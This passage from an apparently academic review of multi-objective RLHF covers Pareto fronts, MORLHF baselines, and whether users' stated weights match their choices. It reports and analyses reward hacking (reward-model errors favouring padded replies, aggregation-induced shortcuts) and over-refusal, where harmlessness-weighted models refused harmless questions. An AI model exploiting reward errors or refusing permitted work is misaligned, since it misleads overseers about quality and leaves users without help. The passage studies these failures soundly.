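| Harmlessness and helpfulness, BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| Humour and helpfulness, BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness, Reddit | 43.6% | −0.19 |
| The same with another quality model, Reddit | 43.8% | −0.19 |

Unrelated objectives leave little to trade off, because some replies will be good at both and dominate most of the rest. Among 100 replies with independent scores on two objectives, only about five are nondominated on average, compared with all 100 if the objectives were exact opposites.

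On the Reddit pair in the third row, the choice of measure decides the winner.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served | Gap between best- and worst-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.96 |
| Bone Soups | 1.47 | 0.65 | **−0.18** | 2.26 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 | **1.32** |
| Panacea | 0.79 | **0.67** | −0.62 | 3.14 |
| MAESTRO | **1.48** | 0.60 | −0.28 | 2.15 |

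A different method comes first on each of the four measures. Panacea has the highest inner product but the lowest hypervolume, apparently because it does extremely well on some vectors, with a weighted score of about 2.5 on the best one. MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume, but its lead is far smaller than the variation between its five training seeds.

The agreement test takes little enough compute to run before training a grid, but it is a rough guide. The two Reddit pairs have almost the same agreement, yet MAESTRO collapsed to a single point only on the second. The test also measures agreement only on the starting model's replies. Training may first use up the improvements that help both objectives and then reach replies where the objectives conflict.

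### Is one run per vector an upper bound?

Nobody knows the true front for a language model, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers often use MORLHF as a stand-in. Zhong and colleagues report that people commonly consider MORLHF the upper bound, and Lee and colleagues call it the per-preference oracle, but each team's single model at least matched MORLHF.

The label applies only to the exact optimum. A MORLHF run, like any other trained model, gives only a lower bound on the best achievable score at its preference vector. Methods that use less compute can beat it by optimizing better. They can also appear to beat it by drifting further from the reference policy, if the plot shows reward without the KL penalty.

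MORLHF is also a weak standard because few researchers have enough compute to tune it. Lee and colleagues tested three learning rates for MAESTRO and Bone Soups and found that the choice moved both fronts. They didn't repeat the test for MORLHF, where each extra learning rate would have taken another 102 GPU hours. Their tables of results over five seeds also omit MORLHF, which would have needed about 510 GPU hours for five seeds at eleven vectors.

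Their theoretical guarantee for a conditioned policy depends on $\varepsilon$, the policy's largest shortfall from the best achievable score at any vector. They correctly point out that the largest gap between MAESTRO and MORLHF gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. But when MAESTRO matches MORLHF, this bound is near zero, and $\varepsilon$ could still be large if both fall well short of the optimum.

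Researchers can check a set of MORLHF runs without any more training. If the run for $\mathbf{w}_i$ found the optimum, its scores must satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}_i^\top\mathbf{J}_i \ge \mathbf{w}_i^\top\mathbf{J}_j \quad\text{for every other run } j,$$

with the KL penalty included in $\mathbf{J}$. Eleven runs allow 110 such comparisons. If another run's model wins under $\mathbf{w}_i$ by more than sampling noise, run $i$ missed a better policy, as the syntax-heavy run on process diagrams did. Passing the check proves less, since every run could have stalled.

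A more demanding test, similar to the one for gaps in the front, is to keep training the best model found so far for $\mathbf{w}_i$ and check whether its weighted score rises.

The formula for the exact optimum also gives a true ceiling in principle, which is $\beta$ times the average of $\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$ over prompts, where $Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$ is the average of $\exp(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}/\beta)$ over the reference policy's replies. Researchers could estimate this ceiling by sampling those replies. But when $\beta$ is small, a few rare, high-scoring replies make up most of $Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$, so an estimate from a limited sample will usually be too low.

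## Whether the measured front reflects what people want

A policy could maximize its reward models' scores and still produce replies that people don't want. Most published fronts have reward-model scores on their axes. In the hierarchical-experts experiments, for example, Li and colleagues generated replies at 11 preference vectors for two objectives and 13 for three, and scored them with the reward models. They used GPT-4's judgements only as a supplement.

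### How a front can improve without helping users

Suppose reward model $i$ gives a reply the score $\hat r_i = u_i + e_i$, where $u_i$ is the score people would give it and $e_i$ is the model's error. The optimal policy for a weighted sum is then

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{u}}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{e}}{\beta}\right).$$

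The last factor makes overrated replies more likely, and its effect grows as the KL penalty shrinks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this can happen even when a reward model is accurate on average, because optimization concentrates on replies with large positive errors.

Suppose the reference policy gives two equally harmless replies equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$. The reward model and users both rate the plain reply 0.6 for helpfulness. The padded reply gets 0.9 from the reward model but 0.4 from users.

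| Weight on helpfulness | Probability of the padded reply | Measured helpfulness | Helpfulness to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.89 | 0.41 |

As the weight rises, measured helpfulness increases without lowering measured harmlessness, but users get worse replies. The padded reply dominates the plain one on the measured scores, and the users' scores reverse that dominance. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore argues that Pareto optimality among the measured rewards isn't sufficient when the true reward is unknown.

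The ends of the front are the most exposed to a single reward model's errors, because the formula multiplies the helpfulness model's error by $w_1/\beta$. If two reward models make independent, similarly sized errors, the error in their weighted sum is about 29% smaller at equal weights than at either end. But if both models overrate long replies, the errors don't cancel and the middle of the front is no safer. Hypervolume can make the problem worse, since a distant reference point increases how much the ends contribute to it.

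The best-known evidence that this happens in practice is a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger, "gold-standard" one (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This happened in both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, so picking among an unchanged model's replies doesn't avoid the problem.

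*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another failure. Every reward is valid, but a fixed weighted sum gives very different replies the same total, and the model learns a shortcut. This failure is easier to detect because a plot of the separate scores would show which objective the model had neglected.

### Scoring the same replies with different reward models

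A front that depends on one reward model's errors should shrink when another model scores the same replies. Lee and colleagues ran the most informative test of this, rescoring the replies each method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and Anthropic's data. The front of Rewards-in-Context shrank and fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to Rewards-in-Context learning to reproduce target scores from particular reward models, which makes it depend on those models the most.

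MAESTRO's lead is therefore not specific to one pair of reward models. However, the test can't rule out errors that the old and new reward models share. *Multi-Reward Hacking* notes that shared errors are also why combining several reward models reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

The rescoring also exposed a fault in the harmlessness model used for training. On Anthropic's data, models set to put most of the weight on harmlessness refused questions that carried no risk, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals high, while the new one scored them low. Under the new scores, a user who asked for more caution in the harmlessness-heavy half of any method's front would have received replies that were both less helpful and less harmless. An earlier book, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists such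 over-refusal among the common signs of over-optimization in early chat models.

Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and refusal is the correct response, but their sample prompt, about which animals one can hunt for fun, is less clear-cut. With all the weight on harmlessness, MAESTRO refused to answer. At equal weights, it listed deer, turkeys and other game and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence, a reply many people would consider safe.

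A similar doubt applies to the rise in UltraFeedback scores when Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the rise came from better replies and how much from the reward model penalizing repetition, and that they would need an independent evaluator to find out.

### Evidence from human raters

Few studies ask people to judge these models, and those from 2025 test only part of what a front is supposed to show. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports a small human comparison with baselines on ten sets of ten questions, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Its model ranked first for helpfulness and was competitive on harmlessness. The evidence that users can adjust the balance smoothly came from preference models rather than people.

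*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) comes closer to testing the trade-off. Crowdworkers saw a question, two replies and a preference vector for helpfulness and verbosity, and chose the reply that fitted the vector better. Three workers judged each pair, for one cent per comparison. The sample instructions used the vector (0.7071, 0.7071), which weights the two objectives equally, but few workers would recognize that. The instructions also defined verbosity as an appropriate length, neither too short nor too long, which makes it closer to a second kind of helpfulness than to a competing objective.

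Those workers judged whether a reply suited a preference that the researchers had supplied. In a more direct test, participants would state their own weights, then choose among unlabelled replies generated with several preference vectors. If the weights reflect what people want, participants should tend to choose the replies generated with their own weights.

More human judgements won't necessarily make each axis a faithful measure, because a single score can't represent every pattern of group opinion. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of judgements favour the first of three replies over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split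 for each pair. The replies would look identical on that axis of the front, even though the judgements clearly favoured one reply in each pair. The paper also shows that a more detailed reward model can expose more of these cycles, because it distinguishes replies that a cruder one treats as the same.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. MAESTRO's results come from Llama-2 7B, with replies of at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness were built on GPT-2 Large. Tsoi and Dönmez used one 7-billion-parameter model per dataset, two objectives at a time and a single random seed. Some 2026 experiments use 27-billion-parameter models, but a front for short replies is weak evidence of how a much larger model would balance the same objectives in a long conversation.

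### Choosing the trade-off before or after training

An accurate front does not determine who picks a point on it, or when. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that training a model for one set of weights makes it worse for anyone whose weights differ. The alternative is to keep the criteria separate, sample several replies from the original model, and select one after learning what the user wants.

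The original A/B/C example, with B at (0.7, 0.7), shows the size of the effect. A developer trains for weights of (0.9, 0.1) with $\beta = 0.1$, but a later user wants (0.1, 0.9).

| How the system chooses a reply | Average score under the user's weights |
|---|---|
| One reply from the policy trained for (0.9, 0.1) | 0.17 |
| Best of four from the policy trained for (0.9, 0.1) | 0.34 |
| One reply from the reference policy | 0.57 |
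| Best of four from the reference policy | 0.85 |
| One reply from a policy trained for (0.1, 0.9) | 0.88 |
| Best of all three possible replies | 0.90 |

Gans proves that the best possible reply beats an average reply from the trained policy when the two sets of weights favour different replies and the KL penalty is small enough. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the trained policy gives only the reply that is best for the training weights, and the score in the first row falls to 0.10.

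The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because it compares one random reply with the best of all possible replies. The reference policy fails that comparison too, and the inequality holds for any KL penalty. The two best-of-four rows are a fairer comparison, and they still support Gans's main point. Training for the wrong weights made C so rare that four attempts seldom produced it.

Selecting afterwards takes more computation for every request, because the system must generate four candidates instead of one and score each on every objective. The example also favors this method, because a third of the reference policy's replies are the one the user wants. If only one in a thousand were, the system would need about 700 samples for an even chance of producing it. Training for the right weights makes such a reply common, so the system can produce it on the first attempt.

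Gans accepts this case for building preferences into the model. If the objective is stable and the reward model is accurate, RLHF can only raise expected performance, whatever the size of the KL penalty. RLHF is most useful where latency or computing budgets rule out drawing many samples. If the weights might change but training is still the only practical option, Gans recommends a larger penalty, which limits both the loss for other users and the exploitation of reward-model errors.

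People may also make poor use of a choice that a developer leaves to them. Gans cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode them with their own less accurate judgements. Radiologists and the system did so poorly together that the researchers recommended giving many cases to one or the other alone. The study was about diagnoses rather than chatbots, but choosing weights for several objectives also takes effort, and a sensible default would spare users that work.

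Gans argues against a policy trained for one fixed set of weights. The argument doesn't apply to a conditioned policy that responds well to its preference vector, because such a policy can give each user a suitable reply on the first attempt.

Someone must still decide which choices to offer. In one of Chen and colleagues' RACO examples, a user asked for sexually explicit writing. The model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused, while the model trained with equal weights declined to write anything explicit but offered a romantic scene built on character and atmosphere. A developer could reasonably prefer either reply. Tsoi and Dönmez would offer an adjustable control only where objectives really compete, and would let the people affected choose which trade-offs to expose.

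### Do people's stated weights match their choices?

All of this assumes that users can say what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this assumption with PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities of an AI's replies were to them. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participants rated every answer.

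The stated priorities are hard to turn into weights because people rated nearly everything as important. The average rating was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 81 for safety. Scaling the helpfulness and safety ratings to sum to one gives weights of about (0.53, 0.47), but these are weak evidence of how much safety anyone would give up for a more helpful reply.

The match between people's priorities and their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. On average, people who cared more about a quality did not reliably give higher ratings to replies with more of the corresponding feature. The researchers then used other participants' impressions of each language model. People who prioritized a quality did give higher ratings to models that others had found strong on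 it, by about 0.9 points on a 100-point scale for a typical difference in priorities. This small effect remained after the researchers adjusted for each model's general reputation for quality. Weights may therefore reflect users' priorities if the reward models capture qualities as people perceive them, but may reflect them very little if the reward models rely on surface features.

Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, had the strongest link to ratings. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher on average. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but participants' priorities among the surveyed qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave it. A control labelled "shorter" may therefore be easier to use than one that sets helpfulness to 70%.

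Researchers could also infer the weights from people's choices. With two objectives, Shi and Knox's method could estimate a weight to within 0.01 after seven reliable answers. But its questions are about hypothetical outcomes, so people would again be judging abstract qualities rather than actual replies.

Inferring weights from ratings of real replies avoids that problem but needs more data than most users provide. In the PRISM data, people differed consistently in how they weighted several features, but six conversations were too few to estimate one person's weights well. Adding personal information improved predictions of which reply someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved them by 1.11. The comparison may understate the value of personal weights because the replies came from 21 language models of differing quality,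 and when one reply is better on every objective, people will choose it whatever their weights.
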